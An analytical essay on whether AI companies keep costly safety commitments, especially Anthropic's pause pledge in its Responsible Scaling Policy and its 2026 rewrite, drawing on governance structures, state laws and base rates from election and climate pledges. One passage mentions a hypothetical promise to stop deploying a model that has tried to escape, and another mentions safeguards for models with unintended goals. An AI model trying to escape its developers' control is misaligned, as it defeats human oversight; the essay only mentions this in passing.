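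If he is right, the people who can waive this device are largely the people it is supposed to restrain. Their need for employees' support is still a real obstacle. If the founders tried to weaken the trust to avoid a pause, employees might refuse to help, though many of them own shares or have friends whose jobs depend on the next model. Employees could also side with the founders against trustees they thought too timid. The OpenAI board crisis of 2023 showed how much staff support can matter when a board turns against a chief executive.

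The structure does far more to protect the founders from investors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power, and that the aim was to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. Investors who hated a pause could sell their shares but could not vote the leaders out. Founders would therefore risk less personally by pausing, which makes a promise to pause more believable from a founder who wants to keep it. But shareholders also could not remove a founder who broke that promise.

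Selling shares hurts the founders too. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Zinner reports that the shares ended 20 November, the day the sale closed, at $88.91, which made each holding worth about $21 billion. A 10 per cent fall from that price would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, so their chosen causes would bear most of that loss.

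The founders' control has limits that could matter in a crisis. Lichtenberg reports that if most of them cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. A split among the founders over a pause could therefore let investors decide a shareholder vote that the founders would normally control, but not who fills the trust's four board seats. The founders' share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

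Suppliers also have leverage. Amazon and Google hold large stakes in Anthropic without ordinary votes, but Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. He adds that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Still, even if its leader is shielded from shareholders, the company is exposed to others who would lose money in a long pause.

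If the trust did gain the final say, the trustees' judgement would matter more than their independence. In October they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People without a financial stake may still think continuing is right, especially if they worry about China. For the next few years, a forecaster should probably give most weight to what the founders would do, and some to the chance that the trust's directors would resist them.

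### Outside evaluators

Evaluators can make outsiders more likely to discover a breach. In the worked example, if outsiders would discover half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 20 to keep the leader to her promise. If they would discover nine in ten, a penalty just above 11 is enough.

How much reviewers discover depends on their access. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the evaluation group METR, assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drawing on evidence from an earlier review. Anthropic had shown METR five passages redacted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and had answered more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see, so that readers know which judgements they have to take on trust.

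That gave METR considerably more than the public had, but a reviewer who works from documents and written answers can easily miss what nobody thought to mention. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators who have employee-like access. They might hear about a worrying result before anyone has written a report on it, or notice that a team has stopped running a certain test. They will be less useful if they become so friendly with the staff that they adopt their view of the race.

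Anthropic offered this access voluntarily, so it can presumably withdraw it quickly unless a contract prevents that. But outsiders would probably notice, and removing evaluators during a crisis would signal that something was wrong. Amodei writes that he hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. Until then, a forecaster would want to know whether evaluators may publish without permission, because a finding that stays inside the company creates no public penalty.

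Evaluators could be more valuable if several companies had them at once. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. If a trusted outsider could confirm to each company that its rivals had really paused, the company would have less reason to fear that pausing would only give them the lead.

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have turned some voluntary practices into legal duties. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These developers train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law also protects employees who raise the alarm about serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers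 with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

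None of these requires a developer to pause. A developer can publish a framework that never mentions pausing, follow it exactly, and train whatever it likes. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 came closer. It would have prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

If a company puts a promise to pause in its framework, SB 53 makes the promise enforceable while it remains there. The company can waive the promise by revising the framework, and because it has 30 days to publish the change, the public might not learn of it until a month after the decision it affected. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep firm promises out of the framework, so a company may promise less in writing than its leaders intend to do.

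The fines are far too small to deter a large company by themselves. California's go up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $1 million for a first violation. If one unit in the worked example stood for $1 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion, ten thousand times as much. A breach would also bring bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits from investors, which could cost much more than the fine. The laws probably matter mainly because they make breaches harder to hide. An executive who quietly ignored the framework would risk exposure by legally protected employees and, in Illinois from 2028, by auditors.

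The companies cannot waive the laws, though legislators can amend them and Congress could override them. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argues that a federal law should displace state rules only on the safety functions that law covers. It also proposes requiring regular risk reports and evaluation by independent experts, which would go further than California and New York do.

Those proposals would still leave the decision to pause with the company. Amodei's November essay goes further. Its principles for a federal law include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These limits would bind his American rivals as well as Anthropic, so Anthropic would not fall behind them by obeying. The limits would not bind Chinese developers, so an American lab leader who saw them as the closest rivals would still have a reason to want the limits repealed.

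## How often public commitments are kept

Political scientists have followed thousands of election pledges from the campaign to the outcome. Business researchers have done the same with corporate climate targets, and computer scientists with the commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Parties and companies keep, at least in part, more than half of the promises that outsiders can check. But most of those promises required far less sacrifice than a pause in training would.

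### Election pledges

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared over 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries with what governments did after the elections. The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if they could later check whether it was fulfilled. This rule excludes general statements such as "We support fair treatment for all" but includes a plan to cut a particular tax, even if the party says only that it favours the cut.

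An earlier manuscript of the study, by Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), has more detailed figures, based on 18,743 pledges. Parties that entered government fulfilled 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59 per cent, at least partly. "At least partly" is a generous standard, but researchers who judged the same evidence separately agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether a party had fulfilled a pledge fully, partly or not at all.

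Parties that governed alone kept their pledges most often. In Britain, where a single party held a majority throughout the period studied, governing parties at least partly fulfilled 86 per cent of their pledges. Other things being equal, the odds that a party in a majority coalition fulfilled a pledge were about a third of the odds for a party governing alone with a majority. If the party governing alone had an 80 per cent chance of fulfilling a pledge, the coalition party would have about a 58 per cent chance. An AI company that can pause without anyone else's consent resembles a party governing alone, while one that needs the consent of suppliers, investors or a parent company is more like a coalition partner.

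Governing parties fulfilled 89 per cent of their pledges to keep something unchanged. Excluding these pledges, their overall rate falls from 59 to 56 per cent. A company's promise to keep publishing its test results is this easier kind of pledge, whereas a promise to halt training requires the company to change what it is doing.

Some pledged actions would have happened without the pledge. In Germany, 45 per cent of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled, often because the government had promised something similar or the policy was uncontroversial. So a forecaster should not assume that a pledge caused the action that followed it.

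Inexperience also seems to matter. Parties that had never governed had roughly half the incumbents' odds of fulfilling a pledge, although the difference was not clear when coalition parties were examined separately. Thomson and colleagues suggest that such parties may not expect to win and so make promises that are hard to keep. OpenAI may have been in a similar position in 2018, when it promised to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI, because few people then expected anyone to build AGI soon.

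Outside pressure makes promises harder to keep. Thomson and Schneider (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, studied more than four decades of promises in 12 democracies and found that governing parties kept a smaller share where the economy was more globalised. In their American survey experiment, voters punished politicians for breaking a clear promise even after reading about the international constraints that had made it hard to keep. Voters seem to expect politicians to foresee such constraints, which is close to Hobbes's strict rule about promises.

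### Why people expect less, and why easy promises dominate

Thomson and colleagues cite an international survey in which, in 31 of 33 countries, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises. Thomson and Brandenburg (2018) note that only a minority of British respondents agreed, although researchers typically find that British governments fulfil more than 70 per cent of their pledges.

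Part of the explanation is that people define promises more loosely than researchers do. Thomson and Brandenburg cite interviews with Swedish citizens whose understanding of pledges was broad and vague. Someone who counts "a fairer country" as a promise will find promises broken much more often than someone who counts only specific tax cuts.

In two online experiments with 13,000 and 10,000 participants, *Asymmetric Accountability* found that broken pledges often affected people's opinion of a government more than fulfilled ones did. *The effects of party identification on perceptions of pledge fulfilment* argues, using Portuguese data from 2011, that people who dislike a government are more inclined to see its pledges as unfulfilled.

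But Thomson and colleagues report that people can often tell accurately whether a party kept a specific promise. When they judge a party's overall record, they may be thinking of the few promises they care about, while researchers give every pledge in a manifesto the same weight. *Which Promises Actually Matter?* (2021) instead weighted each promise in the 2017 British Conservative manifesto by how central members of the public thought it was to what the party was offering. This lowered the party's measured rate of promise-keeping by 21 percentage points. Promises about the European Union counted seven times as much as they did under equal weighting, and miscellaneous administrative promises less than half as much.

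This is a single manifesto, from a government that spent its term struggling over Brexit, so the drop may be unusually large. A promise can also be important to voters without being hard to keep. Still, a long list of promises will usually contain many easy ones, because the speaker gives up little by adding them. Suppose an AI company makes 95 easy promises and keeps 90, and makes five hard ones and keeps one. It has kept 91 per cent of its promises, but someone forecasting whether it will pause should give much more weight to its record of keeping one in five hard promises.

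### Climate targets that disappeared

Corporate climate targets are a closer comparison than election pledges, because companies set them voluntarily, nobody enforces them, and they often come due years later under different managers. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang studied 1,041 firms with emissions targets for 2020.

| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
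| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

Of the firms that reported a result, 88 per cent had met their target. If every firm that did not report missed its target, the success rate would be 61 per cent. The true figure is probably between the two, since firms with good news have a reason to publish it. The pandemic cut business activity in 2020, which may have helped some firms reach targets they would otherwise have missed.

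Finnair, Finland's national airline, is one of the firms whose target disappeared. When 2020 arrived, its financial statements did not mention the target, and the company had instead set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Even the firms that reported a failure said little about it. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88, and only 16 openly said the firm had missed its target. None of the 88 put out a press release about it, and the media covered three of the failures. The researchers found no significant reaction in the stock market, in shareholders' proposals or in environmental scores. By contrast, firms had gained better media coverage and higher environmental scores when they announced the targets (Lu 2025). Like the leader in the worked example, these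 firms kept the benefit of promising whatever they did later, and they faced almost no penalty for failing.

Larger tests of corporate promises are coming. According to Tonello (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, 84 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and many of those targets are at risk. AI companies will find it harder than Finnair did to quietly drop a famous promise, because journalists and campaigners compare each version of their safety policies. But a forecaster should expect companies to abandon more promises by going silent or changing the wording than by admitting a breach.

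### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find flaws, protecting the models' weights from theft, and publishing what the models can and can't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024.

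The research team divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. Two researchers separately searched what each company had published and scored it 1 or 0 on each indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. For example, the companies had agreed to work on "protecting children" without saying what that would involve.

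The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13.3. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. If so, the first group scored higher partly because it had less to change, as with pledges to maintain the status quo, which also have a high fulfilment rate.

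The weakest area was the security of model weights, where companies averaged 17 per cent and 11 scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but with 11 zeros and no score above 66.7, the average can't be higher than 21.) The companies also did badly on paying outsiders to report flaws, at 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned any points for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let a federal institute test their models.

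Companies scored highest on marking AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them, with an average of 92 per cent. But half of the companies scored well without doing anything, because they had no models that made sound or images. Without the four indicators for marking, the overall average falls to about 47 per cent. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models.

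A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their weights, and they had agreed to publish proof only for the commitment on public reporting. The scoring can also be too lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores therefore measure how well companies document their good conduct, and they are weak evidence of what a company would do if keeping a commitment hurt its business.

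### The index on pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers promises that require companies to give up more. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, and no company scored above a C+. The index found that four companies had weakened or voided their pause pledges, in different ways. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause by itself with one to consider a pause, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and Google DeepMind in effect abandoned the pause commitments in its earlier versions.

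The institute has strong views of its own on AI development. In March 2023 it published the open letter calling on all AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, however well it keeps its own promises. The reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator, so the grades are less reliable than the finding about pause pledges.

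The index also describes statements that Anthropic and OpenAI made within days of each other in the first half of 2026, endorsing the option of a slowdown or pause. Both companies said that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at once, on terms that others could verify. OpenAI paused its most advanced training that summer and Anthropic delayed a training run in November, both without such an agreement. A forecaster who took the stated conditions literally would have predicted no pause that year. Both pauses were limited, but they show that a company can do more than its stated conditions require.

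### Well-known commitments and what became of them

In July 2023, OpenAI made one of the costly promises that are easiest to check. It announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that the team never came close to getting 20 per cent.

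According to Quartz, one source said OpenAI had never made clear whether the team would get 20 per cent each year for four years or 5 per cent a year. OpenAI later said that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still honouring the pledge. But the 2023 announcement introduced the team and the computing power together, so most readers took the pledge to be for the team. OpenAI's top score on the White House commitments did not reflect any of this, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published, but they did give OpenAI a zero for empowering its trust and safety teams.

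Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model, and lost the contract, according to the index. This is good evidence that its leaders will give up revenue to keep a stated limit, but it doesn't show that they can enforce the limit in the field. When reporters asked Amodei about a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the model. He maintained that the use had not violated Anthropic's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

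The 16 companies that signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024 also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Of the signatories in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published one by June 2026, but Mistral and Z.ai had not. Writing a framework is much easier than pausing, so changed incentives don't explain the delay well. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models such as its own, whose users can add their own safety controls. This suggests that Mistral never thought its own framework mattered much.

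| Commitment | What tested it | Outcome | Likeliest cause of any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: build no AI whose main purpose is to injure people | Growing military demand for AI | Google removed the exclusion in 2025 | Changed incentives |
| OpenAI, 2018: "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project close to AGI | No clear test, since OpenAI judges who is close | Missing from its 2026 principles | Changed incentives |
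| OpenAI, July 2023: 20% of the computing power "secured to date" for superalignment | The team asked for scarce chips | Never came close, according to Fortune's sources | Changed incentives |
| 16 companies, 2023–24: report what their models can do | Very little, because reporting helps sales | All 16 did | No gap |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, 2023–25: pause at danger thresholds | No publicly known test under the old wording | Weakened or voided by June 2026 | Changed incentives |
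| 16 companies, May 2024: publish a safety framework | A deadline in February 2025 | Mistral and Z.ai had none by June 2026 | Possibly weak intentions from the start |
| Anthropic, by early 2026: no autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance | A Pentagon demand for unrestricted use | Anthropic refused and lost the contract | No gap |
| Anthropic, September 2026: give outside evaluators access like that of employees | Two months of preparation | Work had begun by November | No gap so far |

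Changed incentives appear so often as an explanation for broken commitments partly because outsiders can see them more easily than insincerity or misjudgement. The superalignment pledge could also have failed because the decision-makers changed. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, sat on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 and lost his seat when Altman returned. But the pressure to use chips for products would have existed without the board dispute.

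The pause pledges and OpenAI's promise to assist a rival never faced a clear test. Only three of the commitments that did were obviously expensive to keep. Anthropic kept its limits on military use, Google dropped its exclusion of weapons work, and OpenAI apparently never delivered the computing power it had promised. Three famous cases can't establish a rate, but they don't support applying the 59 per cent rate for election pledges to an expensive promise by an AI company.

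Vague promises are harder to judge as kept or broken. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta was committed to open-source AI. A year later he wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released openly. He had not said which models he meant, so he did not clearly break his promise, and the change was arguably towards caution. Thomson and Schneider found in experiments that politicians lose less support for breaking a vague pledge than a precise one. AI companies that have watched critics compare versions of their policies therefore have a reason to make the next version vaguer.

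### How critics choose their examples

Campaign groups have compiled longer lists, such as ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, a self-described collection of "inconsistent statements, shifting baseline tactics, and promises broken" by AI companies and their leaders. It excludes kept promises, so it has the same selection bias as the famous historical cases.

Many of ControlAI's entries are not promises. For example, it contrasts Altman's remark that AI going badly could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later prediction that AGI would change the world less than people think. That is a change of opinion, or at least of tone. Elon Musk also broke no commitment when he announced his own AI company, xAI, four months after signing the March 2023 letter, though critics often treat this as a broken promise. The letter asked all companies to pause together, and Musk did not promise to hold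 back alone. Still, his conduct is a reason to give little weight to a signature on such a letter.

*The OpenAI Files* argues for reforming OpenAI, using legal documents, media coverage and insiders' accounts compiled by two watchdog groups (Fortune, 2025). Such a collection can reveal how promises fail, including details a company would never publish. Companies also choose what to report, but they favor their successes. Lu and colleagues found 12 press releases about climate targets that firms had met and none about targets they had missed.

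AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, came closer to the political scientists' method by collecting the commitments themselves. It also noted promises that no company had made at the time, such as a promise to stop deploying a model that had demonstrably tried to escape. But the project last updated its assessments in September 2025, before the tests in which companies had the most to lose by keeping their commitments. To calculate a base rate for AI companies, a forecaster would have to update the list and check every commitment on it, including the routine ones.

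## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's promise to pause was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from 2023 until February 2026, when the company withdrew the promise. Outsiders can compare the outcome with what Anthropic's employees and critics had expected.

### The promise and its conditions

When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic was firmer in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies. It called "our commitment to pause the scaling" perhaps the most notable part of the RSP and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

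The policy paired dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and higher numbers meant stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, had four main thresholds.

| If a model could | Anthropic would need |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse, and against theft of the model's weights by attackers other than states |
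| Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | Probably ASL-4 protection, with details to follow |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from models with unintended goals were acceptable |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states, and probably a written case |

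Anthropic committed to treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. It would then add the required safeguards or, if they were not ready, temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause the training until that security was in place. Anthropic would therefore never have to pause if it finished its safeguards in time.

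Anthropic wrote that detailed pause rule only for ASL-3. It had not yet defined ASL-4, and for the higher thresholds readers had to rely on its general promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The policy also had an escape clause, which Anthropic later widened. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall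 risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

This clause was in a footnote to section 7.1.7, which covered ordinary changes to the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) proposed such changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic could therefore drop the promise without waiting for a rival to do anything.

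### What people expected

Critics said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the text stated the conditions. By his own account, he also argued from the start that such policies would help mainly by becoming regulation.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate, asked Anthropic employees whether the company had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. He says they told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP was different because it bound the company, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Habryka published this recollection as a critic, after Anthropic rewrote the RSP, so it is weaker evidence than a record made at the time. But it is consistent with Anthropic's own use of "commitment" and "unilaterally" in 2023.

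After the rewrite, many people said they had expected it, and one said it had been obvious from day one. Williams and Freund wrote in 2026 that they had already thought a pause was unlikely. Nobody can check such claims without a dated forecast.

Some doubts date from before the rewrite. In September 2023 METR, which helped develop the idea of such policies, published a description of them that included a possible escape clause. METR foresaw that cautious companies might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and suggested letting a company continue in some such cases if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Habryka also points to an earlier exchange with Hubinger in which people objected that Anthropic could simply change its policy.

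Those who predicted that Anthropic would change its rule before training past a threshold were right. Nothing that followed supports the prediction that it would openly break the rule.

### What the policy did while it was in force

The promise changed what Anthropic did, though it caused no publicly known pause. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model would give amateur weapon-makers little help, so it activated ASL-3. It developed better classifiers, which automatically block dangerous requests and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time that January to work on the policy, believes the classifiers would be much easier to get around without something like the RSP, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He is less sure that it was worth all the effort.

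Anthropic kept this if-then commitment. But Anthropic (2026) says the burden on its operations was reasonable, so a forecaster can infer little about whether it would keep a much more burdensome commitment.

Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet shortly before applying it. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. The previous version had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that very few employees could steal one. The argument is plausible, but the timing is still relevant to a forecaster.

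Smaller lapses had led to similar changes. Reviewing the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and omitted some basic techniques from other rounds. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself and judged that they had posed minimal risk.

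On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed this capability threshold from the policy. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case about the risks, and it was already publishing reports on them. The timing therefore doesn't show that the company was escaping an imminent pause.

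### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed both the general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards and the safety levels it had reserved for future models. It moved protection against theft by states into a list of industry-wide recommendations that it said it could not follow alone. It promised to maintain the ASL-3 protections already in place, whatever its rivals did.

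Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for safety work. The company describes these goals as ambitious but achievable and does not treat them as binding. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explain why the company is continuing. A report needs outside review only if it covers extremely capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

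A narrower promise to delay remained in an appendix. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it applies when the company has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic would then delay development and release as needed until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay if all its competitors at that level had strong safety measures and its own were worse. Since Amodei thinks leads among American companies rarely exceed a few months, the first condition may seldom hold for long.

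The company's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Another reason was that the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and even an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such a trial ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its case was weak because the evidence was so uncertain.

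Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also said that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause and badly damaged Anthropic, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that no model had. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure.

Anthropic's argument about security is less convincing in one respect. To show how hard the higher safeguards would be, it cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that its top security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard, the minimum Anthropic had promised, with SL4, one level lower. Anthropic had said it might eventually need more than ASL-4, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect models against states in time without something like a pause. Still,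 the RAND finding does not show that the promised minimum was impossible.

### Revisions after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Under the current wording, it "would strongly consider" pausing even where the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it is weaker than the old promise because it names no condition that would require a pause. Later in April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

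The company also kept redefining how much AI would have to speed up AI research to count as "highly capable". One way to cross this threshold is for the overall pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. In July Anthropic specified that the pace itself must rise, so this test would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady. Models could still cross the threshold by becoming able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says it wants to identify when dramatic self-improvement starts and has found that point difficult to define.

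### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and he takes significant responsibility for the change. He says he wanted such policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, give legislators something to build on, and create agreement about risks, but that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He thinks pausing alone in the political climate of early 2026 would have made Anthropic look alarmist and encouraged its rivals. He thinks it might be right in other circumstances, but he could not specify them well enough to promise anything.

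Habryka replied that Anthropic could have said plainly that the commitment depended on what rivals did, if that had always been the case. Its employees had told him they might revise the policy as they learned more, which is very different from following it only if everyone else did. Mowshowitz also accused the company of breaking its promises. Other critics said that calling the RSP a living document had led people to expect better safeguards over time, and that some people had made career decisions because they expected Anthropic to pause.

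Karnofsky answered that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He asked who had promised what and who had relied on it, and said he could not recall hearing such assurances himself. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky's own comments to him had been consistent. Another critic disagreed and quoted a report in which Karnofsky wrote that companies would delay AI "if needed" to get safeguards ready. Karnofsky pointed out that the same report proposed an escape clause for cases where a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model.

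Some critics asked why Anthropic had not kept the old policy until it had to invoke the escape clause. Karnofsky expected that invoking it would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could scrap their commitments as soon as those commitments became inconvenient. He also thought a last-minute change would look worse than one made in advance. The drawback of changing early is that nobody will find out whether a public admission of danger would have moved the government to act.

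Another objection targets Anthropic's argument that responsible developers should not fall behind irresponsible ones. A critic answered that a company is cautious only if it behaves cautiously, so a company that moves as fast as its reckless rival is no longer the cautious one. This is a good reply to anyone who treats caution as a permanent trait of Anthropic. It is less persuasive if Anthropic matches its rival's speed but takes better precautions, which outsiders can partly check in the Risk Reports.

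Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the changes, but became more positive as they studied them. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow. But Anthropic could also have promised something smaller, such as a fixed-length pause. Williams and Freund themselves suggested setting a minimum for safety spending and requiring the board to approve the release of very capable models. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

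### What best explains the change

Anthropic's clearest mistaken predictions were about the world, not about how its leaders would behave. In version 2.2 it called the required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later it said that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. Karnofsky says he overestimated how much tests would reveal about the risks and how willing politicians would be to act on them. The evidence doesn't show that the leaders misjudged their own courage, because no publicly known test forced them to choose between pausing and breaking the rule. A sudden emotional reaction doesn't explain the rewrite well either, since Karnofsky had been pushing for it for a year.

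Changed incentives explain more. In 2023 the promise was easy to make because the higher thresholds were far away. By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years, and Karnofsky believed that meeting the requirements could mean pausing for years. This is time inconsistency, and METR had foreseen much of it in 2023. Karnofsky denies that a sudden rise in danger or new pessimism about regulation prompted the change, and says he was mainly correcting design flaws. But a rule can seem badly designed because it is about to become hard to follow. Critics noted how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company sold shares to the public, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These interests don't refute his arguments, but they are a reason to rely more on the parts that outsiders can check.

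Other evidence suggests that Anthropic revised its commitment on the merits. It published its reasons, kept its existing protections and took on new reporting duties. Ambiguous test results were a real problem, and removing the penalty for declaring a threshold crossed makes it easier to be honest about a model. It also makes it easier to continue after the declaration. A company that was only protecting its business could have made many of the same changes, so the new text alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Future Risk Reports may help, especially if Anthropic ever calls a risk high and then has to decide what to do about it.

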